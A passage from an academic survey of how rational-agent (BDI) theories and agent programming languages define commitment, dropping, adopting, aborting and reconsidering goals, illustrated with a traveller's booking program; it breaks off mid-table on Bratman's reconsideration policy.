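The fanatical and the single-minded agent have different conditions for dropping a goal, although their rows are identical and Rao and Georgeff say that Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent corresponds to a single-minded agent whose beliefs are true. Cohen and Levesque's agent can drop a goal *p* when it believes that *p* will never come true, BEL(□¬*p*), whereas Rao and Georgeff's can drop it when it does not believe that *p* is possible, ¬BEL(optional ◇*p*).

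The two conditions give different results when the traveller is ignorant, for example when she doesn't know whether a strike will close every route to New York. She doesn't believe that she will never get there, but she doesn't believe that she can get there either. Cohen and Levesque's agent has to keep the goal. Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent may drop the intention, and strong realism in fact requires it to. The difference remains even if all the agent's beliefs are true, because an agent can be ignorant without believing anything false.

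This makes single-minded commitment much weaker than its name suggests. A traveller can hardly ever rule out every strike, storm and breakdown, so on a literal reading she would almost never keep an intention to travel. Later writers often describe the single-minded agent as one that stops when it believes the goal is impossible, which is Cohen and Levesque's condition and probably what most designers want. But neither condition takes account of probability, and Cohen and Levesque's can make an agent too persistent. An agent that sees one chance in ten thousand of success does not believe the goal is impossible, so it carries on.

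Believing that something will never happen also differs from believing that it cannot happen. Cohen and Levesque represent each possible world as a single line of events, so BEL(□¬*p*) means that the agent believes *p* will never happen, for whatever reason. A traveller who knows that she always oversleeps, and concludes that she will miss every flight to New York, may therefore drop her goal of going there even though she could get up in time. Rao and Georgeff distinguish the two beliefs by representing each world as a tree whose branches are possible futures. As long as the traveller believes that there is a branch on which she gets up in time, New York remains an option, and she may not drop the goal just because she expects to oversleep.

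### Costs and better offers

Thomason (2016), in *The Little Nell Problem*, complains that Cohen and Levesque's agents can be "overly resolute". He lists seven grounds on which an agent should drop an intention. Success and impossibility are two of them. An agent should also stop when:

- a new opportunity makes a competing goal preferable;
- it learns something that removes its reason for wanting the goal;
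- it could achieve the goal only by sacrificing a more important one;
- it loses a belief on which the intention crucially depended;
- it learns that the goal will come about anyway.

Thomason's claim that Cohen and Levesque provide only for success and impossibility is true of the unrelativised definition, but it overlooks the condition *q* in the relativised version, which covers the loss of a reason. *q* can also cover the other cases if the designer thinks of them. The traveller could commit herself to New York relative to "the fare is under $800 and nothing better has come up". But she has to name the exceptions beforehand, and the events that upset plans are often ones that nobody thought to list.

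In a footnote, Levesque and colleagues suggest that it would be better to give the agent priorities that change over time and let it drop a goal that conflicts with a higher-priority one. This would handle the Chicago case even if no one had foreseen the invitation. But it would require a way to set the priorities, and the traveller might change plans every time the priorities changed.

Thomason thinks the strict definition may suit robots that act as servants and receive their main goals as commands. This seems right up to a point. If the head of department tells a program to get the traveller to New York, the program probably shouldn't send her to Chicago because the hotels there are nicer. But even an agent with no authority to drop a goal needs to recognise when someone else might want to drop it. If the fare had tripled, a good servant would report that before paying.

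### Reasons that release the agent from everything

The freedom to choose *q* also creates the opposite problem. If *q* is "the traveller still feels like going", she can drop her persistent goal as soon as her mood changes, so she is hardly committed to it. In the extreme case, *q* is something she already believes false, such as "two and two make five". The "until" clause is then satisfied from the beginning, and P-GOAL(*p*, *q*) reduces to BEL(¬*p*) ∧ GOAL(◇*p*), a goal with no persistence.

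A broad reason weakens commitment almost as much, even if it looks sensible. If *q* is "going to New York is still the best option", the agent has to compare all its options again to find out whether it is committed. This is close to Davidson's view of an intention as an interim report, and it loses the benefit Bratman gave as the reason for having intentions, which is that they reduce deliberation.

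One reply is that *q* is normally another goal. The traveller commits to going to New York relative to her goal of attending the workshop, so she can't drop the trip on a whim unless she also drops that goal. This helps only partly, because if she can drop her highest goal whenever she likes, she can drop every goal that depends on it just as easily.

Commitments between people offer a better safeguard, because one partner cannot discharge a joint goal relative to *q* by privately deciding that *q* is false. The partners must mutually believe it is false. Levesque and colleagues suggest that *q* could express an expiry date, or an agreement to dissolve the commitment if the partners cannot resolve a disagreement. Such a *q* can be very broad without making the commitment empty, because neither partner can use it alone to drop the goal.

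Rao and Georgeff suggest a mixed strategy in which an individual agent is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. A traveller may change her destination from New York to Chicago, but while she plans to take the noon flight to New York, she doesn't keep looking for another flight. Commitment to the means saves the most thought because each end usually has many possible means. However, the strategy works badly if the fare triples, since she then has a reason to look for a train.

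In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, the computer scientist Munindar Singh argues that a theory of commitment must relate commitment to the rationality of agents with limited resources, and that Cohen and Levesque's definition doesn't do this adequately. For example, the choice of *q* records how committed an agent is, but the definition doesn't help a designer decide how much commitment is sensible.

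### The Little Nell problem

The computer scientist Drew McDermott published this problem in 1982, and Thomason retells it. A villain has tied Little Nell to the railway tracks. Dudley Doright learns of this, believes he has time to save her, and forms the intention to do so. He is confident that he will do what he intends to do and is able to do, so he now believes Nell will be safe. But there is no point in intending something that will happen anyway, so Dudley drops the intention, and the train kills Nell.

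Each of Dudley's steps rests on a reasonable principle. An agent builds further plans on what it intends, so intending something normally involves believing that it will happen. Agents also rightly drop goals that will be achieved without their action. In Thomason's example, Alex intends to buy beer for the weekend, and then a friend says that she will bring some. Paglieri and Castelfranchi's evaluation stage includes the same test, that a goal must not be about to come true by itself. Dudley mistakenly counts the rescue he intends to carry out as something that will happen by itself.

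Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent may drop a goal *p* when he believes that *p* is true, BEL(*p*), but not merely because he believes that it will become true, BEL(◇*p*). Dudley, who is trying to save Nell, therefore can't stop just because he believes she will be safe. The same rule gives a worse result for Alex, who wants beer and believes his friend will bring some. He still has to go out and buy it, because his friend hasn't arrived yet.

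In Rao and Georgeff's solution, an agent can work out that it will reach a goal if it does only what it intends and keeps track of what its actions lead to, and that otherwise it may not. Dudley's confidence that he will save Nell would then depend on his going to the tracks, so dropping the intention would remove the basis for that confidence. Strong realism also helps, since it requires him to believe only that he *can* save her.

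Andrew Haas proposed in 1985 that Dudley's reason for acting is the belief that Nell *might* die. Dudley still believes this after he forms a plan, so he keeps the plan. Thomason replies that if mere possibilities were reasons, agents would have far too many of them. An investor would have reason both to buy and to sell a share, because its price might go up and might go down. And Alex can reasonably stay at home even though his friend might forget the beer.

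Thomason's own solution is to ask what would happen if the agent didn't act. He considers three ways to put the question:

1. *Would Nell be safe if Dudley did nothing?* It isn't clear what doing nothing amounts to. If he doesn't go to the tracks, he will cook breakfast, which is also doing something.
2. *Would Nell be safe if Dudley didn't follow this plan?* Suppose there are two equally good routes to the tracks, and he has chosen one. If he didn't take it, he would take the other, so Nell would be safe either way. Dudley would then drop a perfectly good plan.
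3. *Would Nell be safe if Dudley followed no plan to save her?* She would not, so he goes. Alex, who would have beer without following any plan to get it, stays at home.

Thomason adopts the third. It requires the agent to reason about something it isn't going to do, which McDermott had thought too difficult to program. Thomason argues that it needn't be. Dudley had already planned to spend the morning making breakfast, eating it, washing the dishes and reading a novel, so he only has to check whether Nell survives if he carries on with those plans. Alternatively, an agent could store the grounds for each belief about the future and check whether its belief in success depends on any of its own intended actions. The booking program could easily use this method. If its belief that the traveller will have a seat depends on a purchase it has yet to make, it must still make the purchase.

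In the last case, Dudley and his colleague Dick Daring have each promised to rescue Nell if the other doesn't, and they can no longer talk to each other. If each relies on the other's promise, each concludes that Nell would be safe without him, and neither goes. If each works out that the other will reason this way, both go. If each takes the reasoning one step further, neither does. Thomason accepts that his rule gives no definite answer, since common sense doesn't seem to give one either. A joint persistent goal would settle the matter. Levesque and colleagues prove that partners with a joint goal are each individually committed to it, so neither man could drop the goal until he believed that Nell was already safe or beyond saving. Both would go to the tracks, and although one trip would be unnecessary, that is a much better mistake than neither going.

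### Side effects

Cohen and Levesque select an agent's goal worlds from among its belief worlds, so whatever the agent believes is true in all its goal worlds. This makes BEL(*p*) → GOAL(*p*) an axiom. A dental patient who believes that a filling will hurt therefore has the goal of being in pain, which she should not. Cohen and Levesque answer that such goals need not be *persistent*. If the patient stops believing that fillings hurt, she can drop the goal of pain before she has felt any and while pain is still possible, so she was never committed to it.

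Rao and Georgeff object that this works only if the patient's belief might change, so it fails for a patient who will always believe that fillings hurt. Their own agents, which have extra goal trees, avoid the problem however firm the belief is. The patient can still act on her expectation of pain, for example by bringing a strong painkiller.

Rao and Georgeff solve the problem only for side effects that follow from the agent's *beliefs*. In both theories, an agent's goals still include everything that follows from them by logic alone. An agent with the goal of being in New York also has the goal of being in New York or having its house burn down, because the first implies the second. This is fairly harmless for dropping goals, since arriving in New York achieves both. But a program cannot store every goal the logic assigns to it, because there are infinitely many.

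### Singh's critique and a repair

Singh's *A Critical Examination of the Cohen-Levesque Theory of Intentions* (1992) contains three more technical objections, which Creel and colleagues restate and try to answer.

The most serious problem concerns a theorem about success. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent keeps a persistent goal forever. If the goal isn't tied to a further reason, the agent can drop it only when it believes that it has succeeded or never will. An agent that never comes to believe it will fail must therefore believe at some point that it has succeeded. If it is also competent about the goal, meaning that it never falsely believes the goal achieved, it has succeeded. The argument doesn't require the agent to act, so it implies that a competent traveller who never comes to believe she will fail will be in New York on Thursday even if she stays in bed.

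The problem is the assumption that every persistent goal ends. This is a harmless assumption about agents that try to achieve their goals, but the theory doesn't require them to try. Rao and Georgeff's theorem about blind commitment has the same flaw, and they acknowledge that their proof doesn't use the axiom that connects intention to action. They therefore prove a further theorem about agents that do only what they intend and don't forget what they expect their actions to achieve. Creel and colleagues instead rule out procrastination by assuming that an agent eventually forms a definite plan and starts to carry it out, provided it stays committed and doesn't come to believe its goal is impossible. Whether the agent succeeds then depends on whether it is right about the plan. This assumption blocks the absurd result, but a designer still has to build an agent that satisfies it.

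Singh next objects that, under this definition, an agent cannot intend to do the same thing twice in a row. To intend an action is to have the persistent goal of having done it, and a persistent goal requires the agent to believe that it hasn't yet succeeded. A lumberjack who has just swung his axe therefore can't intend to swing it again, because he believes he has already done so. Creel and colleagues reply that an agent intends an action together with an expected outcome, so they add the outcome to the definition. The lumberjack wants a deeper cut from the next swing, and someone who rings an alarm again wants to warn whoever is within earshot now.

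They conclude that an agent should never intend an action for its own sake. This is a serious drawback because it rules out perform goals, which in van Riemsdijk and colleagues' sense are goals to carry out an action whatever the result. For example, someone who hums a tune twice for pleasure may expect nothing from the second time that the first didn't provide. Counting "having hummed it twice" as the outcome would make the requirement exclude nothing, since every action has an outcome of this kind.

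The remaining objection concerns an agent with several intentions. Under the original definition, the agent must believe, just before it starts, that it is about to do the whole of what it intends. If the traveller intends to pack and to finish her slides, and switches between the two, she would need to know the exact order of the steps in advance. Otherwise she satisfies neither intention, even if she finishes both tasks.

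Creel and colleagues therefore separate weak intentions from strong ones. A weak intention is a commitment to achieve something oneself, without necessarily having a complete plan. A strong intention adds a plan that the agent is about to carry out and believes will work. The traveller can hold weak intentions to pack and to finish her slides, and form a strong one whenever she turns to the next step. If the step fails, she stops believing it will work but keeps the commitment and looks for another way.

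This is a real improvement, and it matches the way people hold plans for next week. The strong intention still asks for too much confidence. A traveller with four minutes to change trains may run for the connection while thinking that she will probably miss it. She surely intends to catch it, but she doesn't believe that running will work. (In the 2005 thesis behind the paper, Creel (2005), *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, the theory also has a trial in software, with a rule-based agent and an encoding of the Little Nell story.)

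### When the grounds for dropping turn out to be wrong

An agent can drop a goal for a good reason and then learn that the reason was false. Suppose the airline announces that no flights will leave before Friday, the traveller gives up on going to New York, and an hour later the airline corrects the announcement. Under the definition of a persistent goal, her commitment ended when she believed the first announcement, and the correction does not restore it. Levesque and colleagues exclude this case by assuming, for simplicity, that an agent that comes to think a goal unachievable never changes its mind.

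*BDI logics for BDI architectures* (Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, 2017) identifies this as a general weakness. Herzig and colleagues find that few formal theories cover how agents revise their intentions or how this interacts with belief revision, and that logicians still have no agreed account of intention. They recommend closer ties with research on planning and belief revision. As a modest step, the traveller could record each goal she drops and the belief that led her to drop it. When she gives up the belief that there are no flights, she could then take up New York again, provided that the workshop is still on and she hasn't meanwhile said yes to Chicago.

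## Adding and removing goals in an agent program

An agent program can drop a goal without deleting it from memory. If its reason for dropping the goal turns out to be false, as when the airline corrects its announcement, the program can adopt the goal again. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues allow for this in their account of how programs drop and adopt goals. Their programs have a belief base, which holds what the program takes to be true, and a goal base, which stores its goals. A program runs in small steps, and each step can change either base.

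### Two readings of "dropped" and "adopted"

On the deletion reading, a program drops a goal when a step removes that goal from the goal base. On the satisfaction reading, it drops a goal when "the program has this goal" is true before a step and false after it. The two readings would always agree if having a goal simply meant storing it. But van Riemsdijk and colleagues also define having a goal in a way that depends on beliefs:

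G(*p*) holds if and only if the goal base implies *p* and the belief base does not.

Under this definition, a program that comes to believe *p* no longer has *p* as a goal, even if *p* is still in the goal base. Adoption has the same two readings. On the addition reading, the program adopts *p* when a step adds *p* to the goal base. On the satisfaction reading, it adopts *p* when G(*p*) becomes true, which a change of belief alone can cause.

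Suppose the booking program stores one goal, that the traveller has a seat on the noon flight. The table compares a program that deletes this goal once it is achieved with one that keeps it in the goal base and uses the definition above.

| What the program learns | Has the goal, if it deletes on success | Has the goal, if it leaves the entry in place |
|---|---|---|
| She has no seat yet | Yes | Yes |
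| The airline confirms a seat | No | No |
| The airline has overbooked and takes the seat back | No | Yes |
| Another passenger cancels and she gets a seat again | No | No |

When the airline takes the seat back, the first program does nothing, because it no longer has a goal about the seat. The second starts looking again. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues point out that leaving the entry in place creates a kind of maintenance goal, and that whether this is desirable depends on the application. It suits the seat but would be absurd for the goal of being in New York. When the traveller flew home after the workshop, the program would stop believing that she was in New York and book her another flight there. Putting a date in the goal prevents this, since flying home on Friday doesn't change the fact that she was in New York on Thursday.

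### Failure rules

Achieving a goal is only one reason to drop it. For other cases, van Riemsdijk and colleagues propose failure rules, each of which pairs a condition on the agent's beliefs with a goal to drop when the condition holds. In their example, an agent wants a certain egg sunny side up and then comes to believe that the egg is scrambled. A scrambled egg can't be made sunny side up, so the agent should drop the goal. The designer works this out in advance and writes the rule, so the agent only has to check whether it believes that the egg is scrambled.

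The egg is an easy case because its condition is permanent, whereas closed airports can reopen. A rule such as "if every route is closed, drop New York" removes the goal for good under the deletion reading. Under the satisfaction reading, it only masks the goal while the program believes that the routes are closed, so the goal returns if the announcement is corrected. But it returns even if the traveller has meanwhile accepted the invitation to Chicago, because the definition does not compare it with her other goals.

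The rules also match goals too narrowly. A failure rule for being in New York affects only that goal and goals logically equivalent to it. Suppose the goal base contains the single entry "in New York with a finished talk". When the routes to New York close, the program keeps this entry, although it can no longer be achieved. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues mention that one could extend failure rules to the logical *consequences* of the goal they name. Here, the program should instead drop the goals that imply the named goal. Dropping the consequences would make the program give up the goal of being in either New York or Chicago merely because it could not reach New York.

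### Why single-minded commitment is expensive

With failure rules, the designer has to anticipate everything that could make a goal impossible to achieve. A single-minded agent would instead drop a goal once it believed that no possible course of events led to it. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues call this much more difficult to implement, because the program has to reason about its own possible futures.

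A program that can choose among ten actions at each step has a million possible sequences of six actions. It can establish that the goal is still possible by finding one sequence that works, but to establish that the goal is impossible, it has to show that no sequence would work, whatever other people might do in the meantime.

To reduce computation, the program can look only a limited number of steps ahead or consider only the futures that its own plans could produce, but both approximations make it drop goals too early. A program that looks six steps ahead will treat a seven-step journey as impossible, and one that has no plan for taking a train will drop the goal of reaching New York as soon as the flights stop. A failure rule requires only a check of the program's current beliefs, and it drops a goal too early only if the designer chose a bad condition.

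### Adoption rules and landmarks

Adoption rules, which give a program a new goal when certain conditions hold, also work differently on the two readings. One such rule is "if the head of department has asked for a report on the workshop, and the workshop is going ahead, have the traveller be in New York". On the addition reading, the program stores the goal when it applies the rule, and keeps it even if the organisers later cancel the workshop. On the satisfaction reading, the program has the goal only while the conditions hold and the traveller has not yet arrived. If the organisers cancel the workshop, the program therefore loses the goal, unless another rule or an entry in the goal base also supports it.

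Van Riemsdijk and colleagues note that this is an open-minded strategy, in which an agent drops a goal when the motivation for it no longer holds. The program needs no separate record of why it adopted the goal, because the reason is in the rule. However, the agent is less persistent. If the organisers cancel the workshop, revive it and cancel it again, the program drops the goal, adopts it and drops it again, perhaps buying and returning a ticket each time.

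Landmark rules can also have an existing goal among their conditions, as in "if the traveller is in Utrecht and has the goal of being in New York, adopt the goal of being at Schiphol". The satisfaction reading works badly here because the first condition becomes false once the train leaves Utrecht, so the goal of being at Schiphol disappears before the traveller arrives. If the program instead stores the goal and deletes it on arrival, the goal lasts for the whole train journey and does not return after take-off. The better reading depends on the goal, and Van Riemsdijk and colleagues leave open whether a program should combine the two readings.

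A plan can also instruct the agent to adopt a goal at a certain point, and possibly to wait until the goal holds before continuing. For example, a plan for the journey might require the agent to be at Schiphol and then to board. This puts the landmarks in order, which the landmark rules alone do not do.

### Adopting and dropping in GOAL

Many early agent languages represented goals as sequences of actions. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues introduce GOAL, a language in which goals describe states to reach. A GOAL program has initial beliefs and goals and a set of conditional actions, each of which it may perform when a condition on its beliefs and goals holds.

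Their example is a shopping agent with the goal of having bought two books, one by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and one by Bratman. Its conditional actions take it to an online bookshop, search for a book, put the book in the cart and pay. The agent can perform each action only while having bought the book is still a goal, so it stops shopping for a book once it has bought it.

Three rules govern changes to its goals:

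- **Automatic removal.** After each action that changes its beliefs, the program removes every goal that it now believes achieved. This is blind commitment, which GOAL uses as the default.
- **adopt(φ).** This action adds the goal φ, but it works only if φ is logically consistent and the program does not already believe φ.
- **drop(φ).** This action removes every goal that entails φ. A programmer can use it to override the default.

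Let *a* be "the agent has bought the Dennett" and *b* "the agent has bought the Bratman". The program starts with the goal *a* ∧ *b*. Its goals also include everything that *a* ∧ *b* implies and that it does not yet believe, including *a* and *b* separately. If it buys the Dennett, it removes *a* but keeps *b* and *a* ∧ *b*, since it has achieved neither.

Suppose the user decides, before any purchase, that he doesn't want the Dennett after all. The action drop(*a*) removes *a* and *a* ∧ *b* but leaves *b*. It has to remove *a* ∧ *b* because a program with that goal must also have *a* as a goal unless it believes *a*. In the limiting cases, drop(true) removes all goals, since every goal implies a tautology, and drop(false) removes none, since no consistent goal implies a contradiction.

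The definitions have a gap. Suppose the program has bought the Dennett and then learns that the seller has cancelled the order. It still has the goal *a* ∧ *b* but no longer believes *a*, so by the definition of its mental state it must have *a* as a goal again. But by the definition of what such an action does, a belief update can only remove goals. The program would need another step to recalculate which goals its remaining goals imply.

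The ban on adopting a goal the program already believes achieved makes sense for a goal such as having a book, but it rules out some reasonable requests. If the program believes that the traveller has a valid passport, the user cannot give it the goal that she has one, as a precaution in case she loses it later. Such a precaution is a maintenance goal, and GOAL's goals are achievement goals.

GOAL allows goals that conflict with each other, as long as each is consistent by itself. An agent can have the goals of being at home and being at the cinema, since it can do one after the other. De Boer and colleagues therefore derive consequences from each goal separately, so the agent doesn't acquire the impossible goal of being in both places at once. Under van Riemsdijk and colleagues' definition, consequences follow from the whole goal base. If the base contained both *p* and ¬*p*, classical logic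 would let the program derive every statement, and each one it didn't believe would become a goal.

### When a plan gets stuck

In *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, Sardina and Padgham compare how several languages treat a goal whose plan cannot continue. In their example, a thirsty agent has adopted the subgoal of buying a can of soda. At the shop, it finds that the soda has sold out but bottled water is available.

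In AgentSpeak, one of the best-known BDI languages, an agent may drop a whole intention as soon as it cannot take the next step. For example, it could give up on quenching its thirst because a shop had no soda. In another language, CAN, the programmer gives a goal a success condition and a failure condition, and the agent keeps trying until it believes that one of them holds. If it never believes either, it could wait in the shop indefinitely for a soda delivery.

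Sardina and Padgham's own language, CANPLAN2, makes the agent drop the soda and buy the water. An agent abandons a stuck plan only if it can act on an alternative now. Otherwise it waits. It looks for alternatives at the lowest level first, to preserve as much as possible of what it has already done. If it has a workable plan for buying soda elsewhere, it tries that before giving up on soda. For the same reason, the booking program would try another flight before considering trains.

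CANPLAN2 agents also go through a fixed cycle, in which they carry out one step of an intention, take in new information from outside, and then remove any goals whose success or failure conditions they believe hold. Sardina and Padgham prove that an agent that starts without such goals will have none at the end of any cycle. They call this a practical approximation of single-minded commitment, since the programmer's failure condition replaces a judgment that the goal is impossible.

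This still leaves one kind of overcommitment, which Sardina and Padgham acknowledge. They assume that a plan the agent can start has a reasonable chance of working. If a drinks machine accepts coins but never delivers anything, an agent with enough coins and no other information can keep trying it forever.

In AgentSpeak, a failure low in a plan can remove the top-level goal. In the KGP (Knowledge, Goals and Plan) model, an agent can also revise its top-level goals directly. *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues, 2008) arranges an agent's goals as a set of trees, each with a top-level goal at its root and a plan for that goal below it. Some top-level goals are reactions to events, and the rest are the agent's chosen desires. In a step called Goal Introduction, the agent uses rules with priorities to revise the chosen goals, so it can replace one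 that has neither succeeded nor failed.

One of their agents is a businessman's assistant that has to get him a plane ticket from Madrid to Denver and a visa for the United States. The visa application requires an American address, so the agent arranges a hotel in Denver. If the businessman then decides to go to Lisbon instead, the agent can replace the visa goal and discard the plan for achieving it, including any hotel booking it has not yet made. Discarding the plan will not cancel a hotel the agent has already booked.

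### The goal life cycle

In van Riemsdijk and colleagues' scheme, goals can be suspended or active. Each goal has its own list of conditions for activating, suspending or dropping it, and the designer's choice of conditions determines the goal's type.

| Goal | Activate when | Suspend when | Drop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement: have a seat | No condition | No condition given | She has a seat, or the failure condition holds |
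| Perform: give a talk | No condition | No condition given | The agent has carried out a whole plan for it without errors |
| Maintenance: have a valid passport | The passport is not valid | The passport is valid and the renewal plan has finished | Never |
| Maintenance with an end: have a valid passport until she stops travelling | The passport is not valid, or she has stopped travelling | The passport is valid, the plan has finished and she is still travelling | She has stopped travelling |

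In the last row, when the traveller gives up travelling, the agent has to activate the sleeping passport goal to drop it, because an agent can drop only active goals. This is odd but harmless. The agent checks the conditions for dropping a goal before it makes or continues a plan, so it won't start to renew the passport.

The designer also decides whether the agent checks a condition while a plan is running or only when it has no plan in progress. Suppose the booking program's plan is to reserve a seat, pay for it and send the traveller her confirmation. If the program checks for success during the plan, it drops the goal as soon as it has paid, because she then has a seat, and it never sends the confirmation. If it checks only at the end, it sends the confirmation, but it will also buy a second seat if a colleague books one for her partway through the plan.

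When a plan ends without success, an achievement goal stays active and the agent makes a new plan. Suspending a goal also suspends its plan, so the agent can later continue where it stopped. If the next action is no longer possible when the agent resumes, it discards the old plan and makes another.

### Cleaning up after an aborted task

The unsent confirmation is a mild example of what an agent can leave behind when it stops partway through a plan. In *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents*, Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2007) studied how an agent can abort a task properly, whether it decides to do so itself or another agent asks it to. Harland, Morley and colleagues (2015) extended this work in *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents*. In their terms, dropping a task means simply stopping, while aborting it also involves carrying out a clean-up procedure afterwards.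 Dropping a task can be appropriate when it has succeeded or become irrelevant, or when an emergency leaves no time to clean up.

In their example, Alice wants to publish a paper at a conference and has a software assistant to help her. The assistant's plan has five parts: get a paper number from her company, keep track of the abstract, obtain clearance to publish, keep track of the writing, and handle the submission. The assistant has completed the first two and sent the clearance request to Alice's manager when Alice learns that she cannot attend the conference.

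If the assistant merely dropped the goal, the manager would still have a clearance request for a paper nobody was going to submit, and the company would keep a number for it. To abort the goal, the assistant has to cancel the request and tell the registry that the number is obsolete. Earlier in the story, Alice only puts the paper on hold for more urgent work. The assistant then withdraws the clearance request but keeps the number, and resends the request when she resumes.

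Clean-up can't always undo what an agent has done. The assistant can't unsend its message to the manager, but it can send another to cancel it. Similarly, an agent that has bought a plane ticket can only ask for a refund. Harland and colleagues call these procedures abort methods and attach them to plans instead of goals. This makes sense because the right procedure depends on what the agent has done. If it bought the ticket with air miles, it has to recover the miles, and if it only reserved a seat, it has to release the reservation.

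The order in which an agent aborts or suspends tasks also matters. When it aborts a task, it must finish cleaning up the subtasks before it cleans up the task itself. For example, if Alice's clearance request quotes the paper number, the assistant should withdraw the request before it retires the number. When an agent suspends a task, it suspends the main task before the subtasks, because suspending the main task may lead it to abort some of them.

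An agent can abort a plan without aborting the goal, since another plan may be better. It also does not automatically resume a suspended task when the conditions for resuming are met. If the travel budget ran out while Alice's paper was on hold, the assistant may abort the task instead. Harland and colleagues do not address when an agent *should* abort or suspend something, and they deal only with achievement goals. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) also covers maintenance goals.

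### Keeping the whole set consistent

Abort methods deal with what a goal has started outside the program. Adding or withdrawing a goal can also remove the support for other goals, intentions and beliefs in the program's memory. Van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge (2007) argue in *Towards a Theory of Intention Revision* that one cannot study changes of intention in isolation, because intentions are closely connected with beliefs about the future and about what the agent can do.

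In *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective*, Yoav Shoham (2009) treats an agent's beliefs and intentions as two databases that serve a planner. The planner adds and removes intended actions, each with a time, and the databases must remain consistent internally and with each other. The agent cannot intend incompatible actions for the same time, or intend an action if it believes that the action's preconditions will not hold. It must also believe that the effects of any action it intends will follow.

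The traveller's week shows how one change can lead to others. Her assistant program has stored the items below, and we can compare what happens if the organisers cancel the workshop with what happens if she accepts the invitation to Chicago instead.

| Stored item | What supports it | The organisers cancel | She chooses Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: attend the New York workshop on Thursday | The workshop is going ahead | Goes | Goes |
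| Intention: fly to New York on Wednesday | The workshop | Goes | Goes |
| Belief: she will be in New York on Wednesday evening | The intended flight | Goes | Goes |
| Intention: have dinner in Brooklyn on Wednesday | She will be in New York | Goes | Goes |
| Intention: have a neighbour feed the cat on Thursday | She will be away | Goes | Stays |
| Goal: have a valid passport | The workshop, and a holiday in July | Stays | Stays |
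| Belief: she has paid for the New York flight | The payment | Stays | Stays |

The cat needs feeding whichever city she visits, so a program that deletes everything connected with New York would delete too much. The passport has two supports, so it should stay if only one is removed. To handle both cases correctly, the program has to record every support for each item and remove an item only when all its supports are gone.

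The two beliefs about the flight also need different treatment. The belief that she will be in New York depends on her intention to fly, so it must be removed along with that intention. The belief that she has paid is about the past, and the program still needs it to ask for a refund.

Whether the program removes the dinner in Brooklyn depends on how strict it is about preconditions. Under Shoham's condition, it must remove the dinner only if it believes that she won't be in New York. If it assumes that she stays in Utrecht unless something takes her elsewhere, it believes this as soon as it removes the flight. Otherwise, it only stops believing that she will be in New York, and the dinner stays in her diary. A program that required her to believe that she could get to the dinner, as in Rao and Georgeff's strong realism, would remove it in either case.

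Withdrawing a goal is easier than adding a conflicting one, because the recorded supports determine what else must go, while adding a conflicting goal requires a choice. *Goal Change in the Situation Calculus* (Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque, 2007) gives a simple policy in a logic of actions and their effects. An agent adopts a goal when another agent requests it, unless it conflicts with a goal the agent already has, and the requester can later cancel the request. If the head of department asks for New York before the organisers in Chicago make their request, the program turns down Chicago, and it would turn down New York if the order were reversed. The policy protects existing commitments, but the order of the requests determines which goal the agent keeps, however important the later one is.

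The choice is harder when no two goals conflict but the whole set does. Suppose the traveller has a budget of $1,000 and has planned two trips that cost $400 each. A third trip at the same price is compatible with either of them, but not with both. The program can restore consistency by removing any one of the three, and the recorded supports don't determine which. To choose, it needs a ranking of the trips or an estimate of what each is worth. It then has to run the abort methods for the trip it removes, which means claiming a refund for any ticket it has bought and telling the people who were expecting the traveller.

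## When to reconsider a goal

A traveller is ready to give up her trip to New York if the organisers cancel the workshop. She has to check her messages often enough to learn of a cancellation before she flies, but not so often that she can't finish her talk. She also has to decide which news is worth thinking about, since she could compare the trip with every new invitation.

Reconsidering a goal means asking again whether to keep it, and the agent may well decide to keep it. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani separates the question of when an agent should reconsider from how it should revise its plans if it changes its mind, for example by cancelling a hotel. This section addresses the first question.

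### Judging habits by their results

An agent can't decide whether to reconsider a goal by working out what it would decide if it did, because working that out is already reconsidering. Bratman's solution is to evaluate the agent's habits instead of its individual choices. In a passage that Cariani quotes, he holds that an agent is rational to keep an intention without reflecting on it if this comes from habits that are reasonable for the agent to have, and he judges the habits broadly by their consequences.

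Suppose the traveller never checks fares after booking a flight, and that over the years the time this saves her is worth more than the bargains she misses. It is then rational for her not to check today, even if she would have found a seat at half the price.

Bratman calls this view two-tier consequentialism, because results justify the habit and the habit justifies the particular decision. He favours a restricted version for people, in which the habit covers only cases where the agent doesn't stop to reflect. If the traveller has reopened the question and concluded that Chicago is better, her good habit of keeping to plans is no reason to go to New York. He conjectures that an unrestricted version may suit the design of artificial planners better. This is plausible, since a designer chooses a policy for a machine's whole working life and can accept some bad decisions if the policy gives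 better results overall.

### The filter and the override

Bratman and colleagues' 1988 design for an agent includes a policy for when to reconsider a plan. New options come from the agent's reasoning about how to carry out its plans or from changes it notices in its surroundings. A compatibility filter checks each option against the agent's existing plans. The agent deliberates about options that fit and ignores those that don't, unless they meet a condition in another component, the filter override. These conditions describe the problems and opportunities serious enough to reopen a plan. When an incompatible option meets one of them, the agent compares it with the intention it conflicts with, and may still keep the intention.

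The Chicago invitation conflicts with the traveller's New York trip, so her filter blocks it. If her override lets through any invitation with a fee above $2,000, she will compare a $3,000 invitation with the New York trip but decline a $500 one without further thought.

The filter saves effort only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. It could, for example, compare only times and places, and reject anything that overlaps with the trip. Bratman and colleagues accept that a simple filter will make mistakes. A "leaky" filter lets through some incompatible options, such as a dinner in Boston that ends too late for the last train to New York. A "clogged" filter blocks some compatible ones, such as a talk in Chicago that the traveller could give by video from her hotel.

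The override can also give the wrong result. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an incompatible option makes it reconsider its plan, and bold when it keeps the plan despite such an option. They illustrate both with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie goes to fix a faulty display and brings a new picture tube, expecting to replace the old one.

| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | What deliberation leads to, or would have led to | Was the choice worthwhile? |
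|---|---|---|---|
| Someone had turned down the contrast | Yes | Turning it up, which is far cheaper | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repairing it, which is slightly better but not worth the time spent deciding | No |
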